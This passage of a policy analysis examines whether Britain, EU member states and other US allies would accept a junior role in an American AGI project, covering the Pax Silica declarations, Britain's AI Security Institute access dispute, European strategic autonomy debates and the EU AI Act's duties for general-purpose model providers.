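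The Philippines may contribute something more tangible. Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica hub to go through Congress* (2026) describes a plan for a manufacturing hub in part of the Clark economic zone, where factories could turn nickel and other minerals into materials for chips and AI. The country's ambassador in Washington said the hub would have no data centres and that officials were addressing concerns about energy, water and the displacement of indigenous communities.

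In return, members can access shared investment opportunities in AI-related projects. At the June summit, American officials also announced Pax Pass, a platform to ease the movement of valuable AI supply-chain products, and the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University. They committed $50 million in foreign aid, which may be the same money as a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama mentioned by Bureaucracy Times. Bureaucracy Times also mentions a proposed $250 million fund whose financing and oversight are unsettled. The U.S. State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for bidders on the Pax Silica AI assistance project describes work in Panama first and in other signatory countries later.

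These sums are small for a coalition that includes Japan and Germany. By comparison, Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Secure supplies, investment and good standing with Washington must matter more to rich allies.

### Does any text promise access to frontier models?

Neither declaration guarantees access to frontier models. The founding declaration is more generous, stating that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of advances shaping the AI economy, which it defines to include frontier models. But this commits members only to try, and the declaration neither defines "trusted partners" nor states that signing makes a country one. Six months later, diplomats at the Evian summit were trying to negotiate this status, which the United States had already mentioned in writing.

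The June ban showed that the sentence had little practical value. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia had all signed it, but the Commerce Department's licence requirement applied to them just as it did to countries that had not.

The San Francisco Declaration is weaker still on access. Its signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but don't repeat the promise to endeavour. They expressly reaffirm the earlier passage on enforcing controls. So between December 2025 and November 2026, when allies were publicly asking for access to American models, the commitment to share technology weakened while the commitment to protect it became more detailed.

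The EU looked for a guarantee of access outside Pax Silica, and only for chips. According to Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission*, the Commission joined on the understanding that a joint EU-US statement of August 2025 already guaranteed access to advanced semiconductors. It planned to ask Washington to confirm that there would be no export restrictions. Chips would let Europeans train and run their own models, but would not entitle them to use Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

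### How much does a signature show?

Most allies gave up very little by signing. In Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, members would need the project's approval to train very large models, and in Belfield's they would help pay for computing clusters in the United States. Pax Silica requires neither. A government that signs can still build its own models, buy Chinese ones and oppose American export rules. EU ambassadors approved it without discussion, which suggests they thought little was at stake.

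The signatures still suggest that even allies that resent American control of AI may prefer joining an American group to staying outside it, particularly when joining requires little of them and others are doing so. Brookings observes that Japan and South Korea fell back on a framework convened by the Americans, even as suspicion of Washington grew fast, because middle powers had built none of their own. The Commission's decision to sign during the ban supports the same conclusion.

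Allies that joined Pax Silica might still refuse a subordinate place in building AGI. Governments can present Pax Silica at home as a gain in independence. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, calls the approach "Collaborative Sovereignty". Governments would find it much harder to make that case for an AGI project whose most valuable asset sat in American data centres under American control.

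Allies would also find it harder to join an AGI project quietly. Brussels could sign a non-binding declaration without a parliamentary debate, but when Pax Silica required land and a new law in the Philippines, the ambassador expected hearings in both houses of the Philippine Congress. Governments asked to contribute billions or limit their own AI development would probably have to win over their legislatures too.

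## Why has Britain tied itself closely to American AI?

Britain signed both Pax Silica declarations, but its links with American AI go well beyond them. Its governments have sought data centres and investment from American developers, and have persuaded them to let British officials test new models before release. They had few alternatives. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) warned that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. All five are American (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Google also owns Google DeepMind, the one leading developer based in London.

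### What Britain offers

Ministers in Keir Starmer's government, which lasted until July 2026, often described what Britain offered AI developers, although nobody has published the British strategy as a single bargain. *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026) promised developers universities, good data, official testing expertise and a regulator that would not burden them with "unnecessary red tape". Kendall also listed four AI growth zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres, and expected them to bring more than 10,000 jobs and £100 billion of investment. *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026) added foreign talent, pension-fund money and government contracts. Starmer's example of the benefits was an old soap factory in Warrington that is becoming an AI data centre.

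Most rich countries can offer land and tax breaks, but fewer can offer anything like the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023. AISI tests models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards under voluntary agreements with developers. According to ITHome's *英国将加强网络防御，AI 国务大臣呼吁人工智能企业加大安全保障力度*, it had tested more than 30 models with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by April 2026, and some developers changed their models as a result. That month AISI showed that Anthropic's first Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments asked to learn from the institute's work.

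Britain has adapted the institute to American politics. In February 2025 it changed the name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* interpreted this mainly as an attempt to please Trump, but called the narrower focus on catastrophic risks sensible. It also quoted a report in The Times that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, intended to make the testing agreements compulsory and was confident that Trump would not object. The agreements were still voluntary in October 2026, so an American developer could refuse to show AISI a model without breaking British law.

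### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes it as an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, exports of data centres and AI models, and common AI standards. Alongside it, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced £31 billion of investment, mostly in AI infrastructure.

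Washington suspended the deal within three months. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, demanded "substantial progress" in trade talks before work could resume. British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated American officials. The deal was not binding, so Britain had no legal remedy.

Officials tentatively restarted work on the tech deal in February 2026, beginning with civil nuclear technology and a possible summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. In late October Kirkwood still called the revival partial. Talks had stalled over online safety rules and Britain's Digital Services Tax, which takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British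 users. Trump has threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. In August the government of Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, said it was willing to discuss the tax, but it reportedly meant to keep it until a global replacement was ready.

This episode supports the fear of American leverage better than the June ban does, because Washington openly made technology cooperation conditional on changes to British trade policy. But it withheld something less valuable, because British customers could keep using American AI while the deal was suspended, and the companies' investments did not legally depend on the deal.

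Some of those investments have disappeared for other reasons. Kirkwood writes that companies have abandoned pledges linked to the deal, and cites a Guardian report from April 2026 that OpenAI had pulled out. She also finds that the British public largely opposes the data centres the plan depends on. An investment pledge gives Britain little leverage over the company that made it. A completed data centre gives it only somewhat more, because an American operator would still decide which models to run there.

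Military cooperation has continued throughout. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence and the Pentagon announced a partnership between their AI offices, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The partnership aims to build systems that both countries' forces can use together and to protect critical infrastructure. The announcement came in the same week as reports that the White House was trying to keep new models from AISI.

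### How much independence does the Sovereign AI Unit buy?

Kendall launched the Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026 with £500 million, so that Britain would be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, a release from her department, DSIT, says the unit will act like a venture capital fund. The unit, chaired by the venture capitalist James Wise, buys shares in British start-ups, gives them time on public supercomputers, speeds up visas for their staff and helps them win government contracts. It first invested in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, and gave computing time to six other companies.

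The unit's remit does not include building a British rival to GPT or Claude, and its budget is too small for one. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million and up to a million hours of processor time. A million hours equals six weeks on 1,000 AI chips, which is useful for a specialised model but far less than a frontier model needs. The entire fund is less than a sixtieth of the £31 billion that the American companies and their partners pledged.

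Hardware may be a better investment. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports that under Burnham the unit backed a chip start-up in August and Fractile, an AI chip designer in Bristol and London, in November. If one of these companies became hard to replace, Britain would have something to withhold, as the Netherlands does with ASML, but firms at this stage are a long way from that.

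The government has announced other sums, which may overlap. City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs ‘British winners’* places the fund within a £2.5 billion commitment to AI and quantum technology. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts a sovereignty plan discussed in September at £1.1 billion. In August, ministers opened a £100 million competition for British AI companies to improve public services. Even if none of this money overlaps, it would support British suppliers and public computing without replacing American frontier models.

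### The dispute over AISI

Britain's strategy has not secured it early access to every American model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI did not get the model, the first time it had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that this pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

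Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, gave a calmer account when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. He explained that Anthropic had told AISI that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so the company had not singled Britain out. AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems first, and justified the request by saying "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Burnham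 had met Trump in New York two days before Politico's report, on a trip where he promoted AISI as a leader in global AI safety, according to Business Standard.

The official also said that this had been American policy with every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American agencies had finished their own review first. Washington was asking to test models before Britain did, as Trump's June executive order had already encouraged. Britain could in principle still have tested each model afterwards, but if a developer releases a model as soon as the American review ends, Britain has no time to find a flaw before the public gets it.

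Washington reversed the request within three weeks. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change and confirmed it in a speech the next day. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the government had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain" access, in talks at the United Nations and at a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Ministers could not easily say they had restored AISI's wider access, because they had never confirmed that it was lost.

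It is unclear how much Britain got back. Narayan named only one model that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported American request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented on the reversal, and no published agreement seems to set out its terms. Asked how long the reversal would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that AISI could test the latest generation of models.

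### Did expertise buy influence?

There is a good case that AISI's expertise helped Britain regain access, and an ally without it would probably have waited longer. AISI has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Developers that cut the institute off lose a skilled outside check on their models, and Washington loses findings that its own small testing body may struggle to produce. NDTV Profit describes the renewed access as preferential and the reversal as a win for Burnham.

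A sceptic would say that Britain used weeks of ministerial effort, and some royal hospitality, to recover what it had in August. AISI was as expert when Washington made the request as when Washington withdrew it, and its expertise did not win Britain an exemption from the June ban. Key concluded at the time, in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, that there is "no exception for best friends".

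Both readings fit the facts. Expertise gave Washington a reason to change its mind, but Washington still made the decision. The influence is also narrow, because AISI can persuade a developer to fix a safeguard but cannot stop a model's release or give British hospitals and banks a right to use it. If Britain joined an American AGI project on these terms, it would be a respected adviser inside the project but would have no vote on its decisions.

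If Britain had made testing compulsory, as Kyle proposed, so that developers had to submit models to AISI before selling them there, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have satisfied both governments and kept to their release dates. They might have pressed the White House to relent, or released their models later in Britain. Such a delay is a serious risk for a country that attracts American companies by promising light regulation.

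### What has changed under Burnham

Before taking office in July 2026, Burnham suggested that he would enforce technology rules more firmly and abandon his predecessor's "tech boosterism". Kirkwood finds his approach more scattered in practice. Burnham moved AISI under the Cabinet Office and raised the AI minister's job to Cabinet level, and on 30 November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that the Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI will get only part of this money, which is separate from the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million.

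The larger change is in what Britain wants from other governments. Burnham intends to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and independent experts check their work. Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". Burnham is therefore campaigning for rules that Trump rejects while needing American cooperation for AISI's tests. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports Narayan as saying that Britain will go further than its allies where public safety requires it. He has not yet imposed a duty on American developers that would test Britain's relationship with the United States.

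### Partners besides Washington

Britain was looking for other partners before the June ban. In April Kendall proposed working on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and insisted that this would not weaken the relationship with the United States. On 5 June, a week before the ban, Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested a technology partnership with the EU similar to the American one (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

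Burnham has turned these ideas into a series of agreements. In August Britain and Ukraine signed a *Joint Declaration of Intent* on military AI, which includes developing models together. In October Britain and Canada promised shared security standards, staff exchanges and coordinated testing, with sensitive reports passing through the Five Eyes intelligence network, according to the text of the *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* printed in the St Kitts Nevis Observer. A November statement with Norway also covers computing infrastructure, for which Norway can supply clean energy. Britain and the EU plan to launch a digital partnership early in 2027 that could cover AI security.

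These agreements mostly concern testing, defence and infrastructure. The Ukrainian declaration is explicitly non-binding, and the Norwegian ministers committed only to explore their ideas. None of the agreements includes a proposal to train a frontier model, so Britain would still depend on American developers for the systems that AISI and its new partners want to test. The agreements could still help Britain, because if several countries relied on AISI's findings, Washington would offend all of them by cutting AISI off.

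The EU partnership may have more drawbacks for Britain than its other partnerships. techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* reports that where the two sides agree to cooperate on a supply chain, Britain would ensure outcomes consistent with EU measures. The supply chains listed include emerging technologies. Washington could eventually object if those measures favoured European suppliers. techUK, a trade association, instead worries that Europe's drive for sovereignty will shut British firms out.

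### The critics at home

British critics of the strategy think the country has already become too dependent to bargain well. For *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, and found that an act of Parliament already contained text from a language model. Civil servants use such models to draft emails and summarise briefings for ministers. Dunn worries that foreign companies could shape the advice behind government decisions, which would be a problem even if nobody ever cut off Britain's access. Most of his sources are anonymous, and the article offers stronger evidence of how widely officials use these tools than of foreign influence on any decision.

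*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, written by three guest contributors to the defence think tank RUSI, treats dependence on foreign frontier models as less of a problem. It argues that Britain and Canada cannot keep up with the United States and China in building AGI and should concentrate on using AI well in industry, health care and defence. For most purposes, it argues, a model close to the frontier is good enough. If so, Britain could tolerate losing the newest American model for a while, provided somebody still sold it a slightly older one.

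Narayan himself has questioned whether Britain can have much influence over technology it does not own. In February, he told start-up founders that Britain needed "greater British technology ownership" before it could demand more influence (*Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, 2026). AISI was an attempt to gain influence without that ownership. In October, on the day he announced that AISI's access was safe, Narayan also argued that Britain must develop more of its own technology, according to LBC (*White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*).

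## Does the European push for autonomy rule out a junior role?

Governments in the European Union have argued for decades about how much they can safely leave to the United States. Their stated aim is strategic autonomy, the ability to act without another power's permission. Most of the governments that use the phrase do not take it literally, though a literal reading would rule out a junior role in an American AGI project.

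The idea of European autonomy comes from defence. At Saint-Malo in 1998 Tony Blair and Jacques Chirac, the leaders of Britain and France, declared that the EU needed a capacity for "autonomous action" in crises where NATO as a whole was not engaged. The EU's Global Strategy of 2016 made strategic autonomy an official ambition, and officials later extended it to trade, chips and data. In a 2020 paper, which they refer back to in *Digital sovereignty* (2026), Burwell and Propp asked whether the EU's search for digital sovereignty was building a "Fortress Europe". The European Commission now has a commissioner for technology sovereignty (CSIS, *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*).

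### Having an alternative, or refusing to depend

The European push for autonomy covers two different aims. A government may want an alternative to the United States in case Washington cuts it off, or it may refuse to depend on the United States at all, even while American supplies are reliable. Blair and Chirac had the first aim, since they wanted European forces that could act alone but did not propose to replace NATO.

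A government could join an American AGI project if it only wants an alternative to American AI, much as it can buy American fighter aircraft and keep an arms industry at home, but not if it refuses to depend on Washington, however generous the offer. Even a government seeking only an alternative would have to reject some terms. Forethought's plan would remove that alternative by barring members from training very large models without the project's approval. The State Department's draft letter on "duplicative initiatives" would do the same if read strictly.

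Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that governments care less about self-sufficiency in AI, which most experts think is unfeasible, than about being able to make their own choices. It predicts that they will combine assured access to foreign models and hardware with some capacity of their own.

Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, objects to "digital sovereignty" because he says it leads countries to duplicate each other's investments. He favours "innovation sovereignty" instead, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). A European minister could reply that a country needs the duplicate in case its supplier cuts it off.

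### Where the governments stand

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty, and national ambassadors cleared the Commission to join Pax Silica the same day. In a prepared statement, quoted in an article republished by the Washington trade association WITA, the Commission said that technological sovereignty "does not equate isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling". The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation of this kind as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty".

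France comes closest to refusing dependence, at least over European public money. Its minister for European affairs, Benjamin Haddad, said in early summer that this money must reduce Europe's dependencies, according to Euractiv's *Douze pays s'opposent à la volonté française d'une préférence européenne*. France has its own nuclear weapons and relies less than its neighbours on American arms, so it risks less by annoying Washington. Yet at the Evian summit, President Macron asked for closer cooperation on American models, so he probably does not intend to do without them.

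Germany is more cautious. Chancellor Merz said in June that Europe had to catch up in AI, but in April his government had wanted Pax Silica signed promptly. Germany also hosts more American troops than any other European country. On 18 June, the week before the Commission signed, Agence Europe reported that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had announced a review of the American military presence in Europe. Nothing public connects that review with AI, but it reminded Berlin that Washington could also withdraw troops.

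The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Denmark also called for a prompt signature at a meeting on 16 April. Denmark did so even though President Trump has repeatedly said that the United States should own Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom. All four countries use or have ordered American fighters or air-defence missiles and count on NATO to deter Russia. The Dutch also have a commercial reason to be cautious about American rules, because ASML sells chipmaking machines to China.

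The Baltic states depend most directly on American protection, and Estonia has stressed speed more than independence. Stanciuc reports that Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued before NATO's July summit that allies, if they moved first, could use any AI capability available to their adversaries. In September Estonia and Latvia joined a group of governments resisting strict "European preference" in defence spending. Lithuania and Poland did not join, but this does not necessarily mean they support France. Poland also relies heavily on American protection, and it does not appear to have taken a public position on a junior role in American AI.

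### Why France objected to Pax Silica

The dispute over Pax Silica shows how these governments settle their differences when Washington makes a real offer. In March the Commission asked member states for permission to negotiate, according to the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions with the Department of State* (2026). Diplomats expected approval on 27 March, but France indicated that it would vote against, and the ambassadors postponed the decision.

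Paulic reported in *France requests more time to authorise European Commission* that France feared the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests. France cited the initiative's US-centred governance and the risk that American technology would become too dominant. Euronews described the French view more bluntly, as a charge that Washington was trying to colonise Europe.

French diplomats denied that they were alone, telling Agence Europe (*'Pax Silica' and semi-conductors*, 2026) that seven other countries also wanted clarification and objected to an American refusal to negotiate. Many governments may have been content to let France take the blame for a delay they wanted too.

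By 16 April the United States had assured the Commission that membership carried no legal or financial obligations, and Italy had joined Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic members in calling for a prompt signature. France replied that the EU first had to assess its real influence in the initiative's governance, according to Paulic's *'Pax Silica'—no new date for green light from EU27*. The Commission and Washington had hoped to hold a signing event in mid-May but missed that date.

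France withdrew its objection in time for the ambassadors' meeting on 3 June, nearly ten weeks after the first attempt. Agence Europe describes the guarantees that the Commission gave member states in a written statement:

- It would work with the Council, where national governments sit, to preserve European unity.
- It would report regularly to the Council and seek its guidance on Pax Silica meetings and any change in the initiative's substance.
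- Membership would leave export controls and the screening of foreign investors untouched.

The Commission had also obtained explicit American commitments that Pax Silica would not duplicate or replace the G7's work. Nick Reiners of CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026) that France gave way after an informal promise that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls, such as those on ASML's machines.

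None of this gave Europeans more control over Pax Silica. France had asked about the EU's weight in its governance, but the guarantees mostly concerned how Europeans would deal with each other and which powers they would keep. Europeans also didn't gain better access to American technology. Roberto Viola, the Commission official who signed for the EU in Washington, had mainly asked for guaranteed access to advanced chips and AI models, but Reiners reports that he didn't get even an informal promise.

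So France seems to have accepted membership because the drawbacks had shrunk, since the benefits had not grown. It may also have concluded that a veto was becoming less useful, because France could delay the EU's signature but could not stop other EU countries from signing on their own. Finland was the only EU country in Pax Silica in mid-April, but Greece and Sweden had joined by early June.

Some French critics still thought joining meant giving up too much. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a translation of an article from the French news site Mediapart, calls membership an advanced form of vassalage. It quotes the political economist Benjamin Bürbaumer, who argues that Washington wants to secure AI's whole value chain, from raw materials to customers who can pay. He may be right about American aims, but the declaration does not oblige any European government to buy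 anything.

Washington could hardly reduce its demands on Europe in the same way if an AGI project needed billions of euros, access to European chipmaking machines or a limit on European training runs.

### Who could commit Europe?

No EU institution could accept an American offer on Europe's behalf, because the EU treaties make national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Each government would decide for itself whether to share intelligence, clear its scientists for secret work or guard a copy of the model's weights.

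Germany could not promise Washington lower tariffs in return for access, because the European Commission negotiates trade agreements for all 27 EU members. It also could not exempt the project's models from EU market rules such as the AI Act. The EU and national governments share responsibility for export controls. The EU keeps a common list of sensitive civilian goods with military uses, while national authorities decide on individual licences.

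If the EU used its long-term budget to buy a share in an AGI project, France or any other member could block the purchase. Brookings points out that the budget needs unanimous agreement, and that a new source of revenue also needs ratification in each country.

The European Parliament could also complicate a binding deal. It attached conditions to last year's trade agreement with the United States and later softened them. Steptoe's *The EU's upcoming tech sovereignty regulations could further disrupt US-EU trade negotiations* describes an expiry date in December 2029 and a suspension if the United States does not meet its commitments by the end of 2026. Pax Silica did not receive such scrutiny. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) lists it among the ambassadors' routine business, with items such as roaming agreements with the western Balkans.

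The larger EU states want to keep control of defence. In September Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, announced a panel of senior advisers on European defence. The French, German and Italian governments stopped it within a week, according to Euractiv's *La France et l'Allemagne stoppent net le nouveau groupe de défense*. Since they blocked even an advisory panel, they are unlikely to let the EU negotiate their place in a secret AGI programme.

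Washington could exploit this division of powers by inviting only some European governments. Forethought's plan would include Germany and the Netherlands among the founders but leave out France. The Dutch would be the most valuable recruit because of ASML. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* called their absence from the original Pax Silica group a big omission. If the Dutch joined an AGI project without the other Europeans, the others would lose their best leverage over Washington.

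A selective offer might not divide the EU permanently. When Finland, Greece and Sweden joined Pax Silica individually, pressure grew on the other members to join together, and Germany and the Netherlands then signed in their own names as well as through the EU. An AGI project might draw in reluctant members the same way, if Washington let them in. But France would have less bargaining power by then, because the early entrants would already have agreed the terms.

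The Commission was worried enough about division that it promised unity in writing. It can offer less on security, where member states also disagree about China. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* argues that without more unity, European AI policy will continue to follow whatever commitments the EU makes to avoid American tariffs and export controls.

### Rules that favour European suppliers

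The push for autonomy has shaped the law most in public purchasing. The strictest rules apply to EU defence funding, and France wants similar rules in the EU's next long-term budget.

| Measure | Advantage for European suppliers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, a €150 billion defence instrument | At least two-thirds European components, and protection for European control of the design | In force |
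| EDIP, a €1.5 billion defence industry programme | The same | In force |
| European Competitiveness Fund, proposed at over €409 billion for 2028–34 | France wants strict preference, with SAFE and EDIP as precedents | Under negotiation |
| Technological Sovereignty Package, June 2026 | More demand for European-made chips, and European hosting for the most sensitive public cloud applications | Commission proposals, which need EU legislation to bind buyers |

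The fund has caused the sharpest quarrel. In September twelve governments, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland, circulated an informal paper opposing strict European preference. They argued that partners from outside the EU would add money, allow larger production runs and make European equipment easier to use alongside allies' equipment. Euractiv quotes one diplomat saying that France was isolated. Another defended the French position, arguing that governments can spend their growing national defence budgets wherever they like, but the fund is European money.

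The twelve were defending more than American suppliers. In their paper, they asked for automatic access to the defence part of the fund for Ukraine and for Norway and the other members of the European Economic Area, and the diplomat who criticised France mentioned Britain and Canada. But American companies would benefit too. In its own informal paper, Washington proposed replacing "European preference" with "made in Europe" or "made in NATO". Under "made in Europe", an American company with a factory in Poland could presumably qualify.

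Fear of American retaliation also affects the debate. The Atlantic Council reports that in August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and laws he considered discriminatory. EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute, says he has increasingly used Europe's technological dependence as leverage in his trade war. The EU could retaliate too, because the United States runs a technology trade surplus with it of about $30 billion a year, according to Steptoe. But the countries nearest Russia would have to weigh such a fight against their need for American protection.

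The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The path to digital autonomy* describes the result of the "Buy European" debate as a compromise by countries that are too dependent to defend the status quo but cannot agree on how to overcome it. Member states hope to agree on the EU budget by the end of the year. France elects a new president in April, and Marine Le Pen, who is far more hostile to the EU than Macron, could win.

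Even the rules that France admires allow some foreign participation. Up to a third of a weapon's components can come from outside Europe, and in June EU ambassadors approved an agreement that lets Canadian companies take part in SAFE purchases. The rules are stricter about design authority, the power to change a weapon without asking a foreign government. If European governments applied that test to AI, a model they could reach only through an American company's servers would fail, but one whose weights they held and could modify might pass, even if Americans had built most of it.

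## Does EU AI law stand in the way of joining an American project?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, doesn't forbid governments from joining a foreign project to build AI. But it regulates the supply and use of AI in the EU, so it could keep the finished model out of European hospitals and offices, which would make membership less valuable.

Few other allies have this problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places with no frontier developer of their own and finds that only the EU legally obliges developers to evaluate their general-purpose models.

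### What a provider must do

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different products, as GPT and Claude can. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that public authorities can be providers too. An American government department could therefore have the same duties as OpenAI.

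The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives every provider four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and show it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

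The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above that level in 2023, so an AGI would almost certainly exceed it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack and theft.

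None of this requires a provider to get the Commission's permission to train or release a model. In June, by contrast, Anthropic needed the US government's permission to serve any foreigner. Forethought's plan is also stricter than EU law in this respect, since members would need approval for their largest training runs.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It covers dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and requires providers to send the Commission a report on each model.

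The first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must persuade the Commission that it complies with the law in some other way.

Most of the American companies that might build an AGI have therefore already agreed to work within the European rules. Those agreements would not cover a project run by the US government itself. Such a project would also find it much harder than a company with European customers to report its risks to Brussels, especially if the work was secret.

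### What the Commission can enforce

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

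The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, confirms that only the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The US government would therefore have to seek lenient treatment from the Commission, whichever European governments had joined its project.

So far the Commission seems to have used only its milder powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

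Three campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament want the Commission to follow these questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU has too little capacity to check. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. There is no public sign that the Commission has fined a frontier developer under the Act, but four months without a known fine is too little to prove him right.

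### One American model in three settings

Suppose the US Department of Energy trained an AGI with money and scientists from several allies. If the model stayed inside American defence agencies, the EU's AI Act would not apply, because its duties on models begin only when a provider supplies a model on the EU market. American forces in Germany could also use AI systems built on the model, since the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A similar exclusion would cover the system's output if the Pentagon sent it to Berlin for military planning.

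European help in building the model would not change this. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Dutch engineers could therefore work on the project, and a German laboratory could host a training run.

Running the finished model in Europe would be legally riskier. Some of the computing that Forethought wants outside the United States might be in the Netherlands or Germany. The Act covers AI systems that providers use themselves in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model built into such a system normally counts as on the market, and the exemption for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. A project that used its AGI for civilian work in a Dutch data centre might therefore take on all of a provider's duties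 without selling anything. It could probably avoid them by limiting the site to training or defence work.

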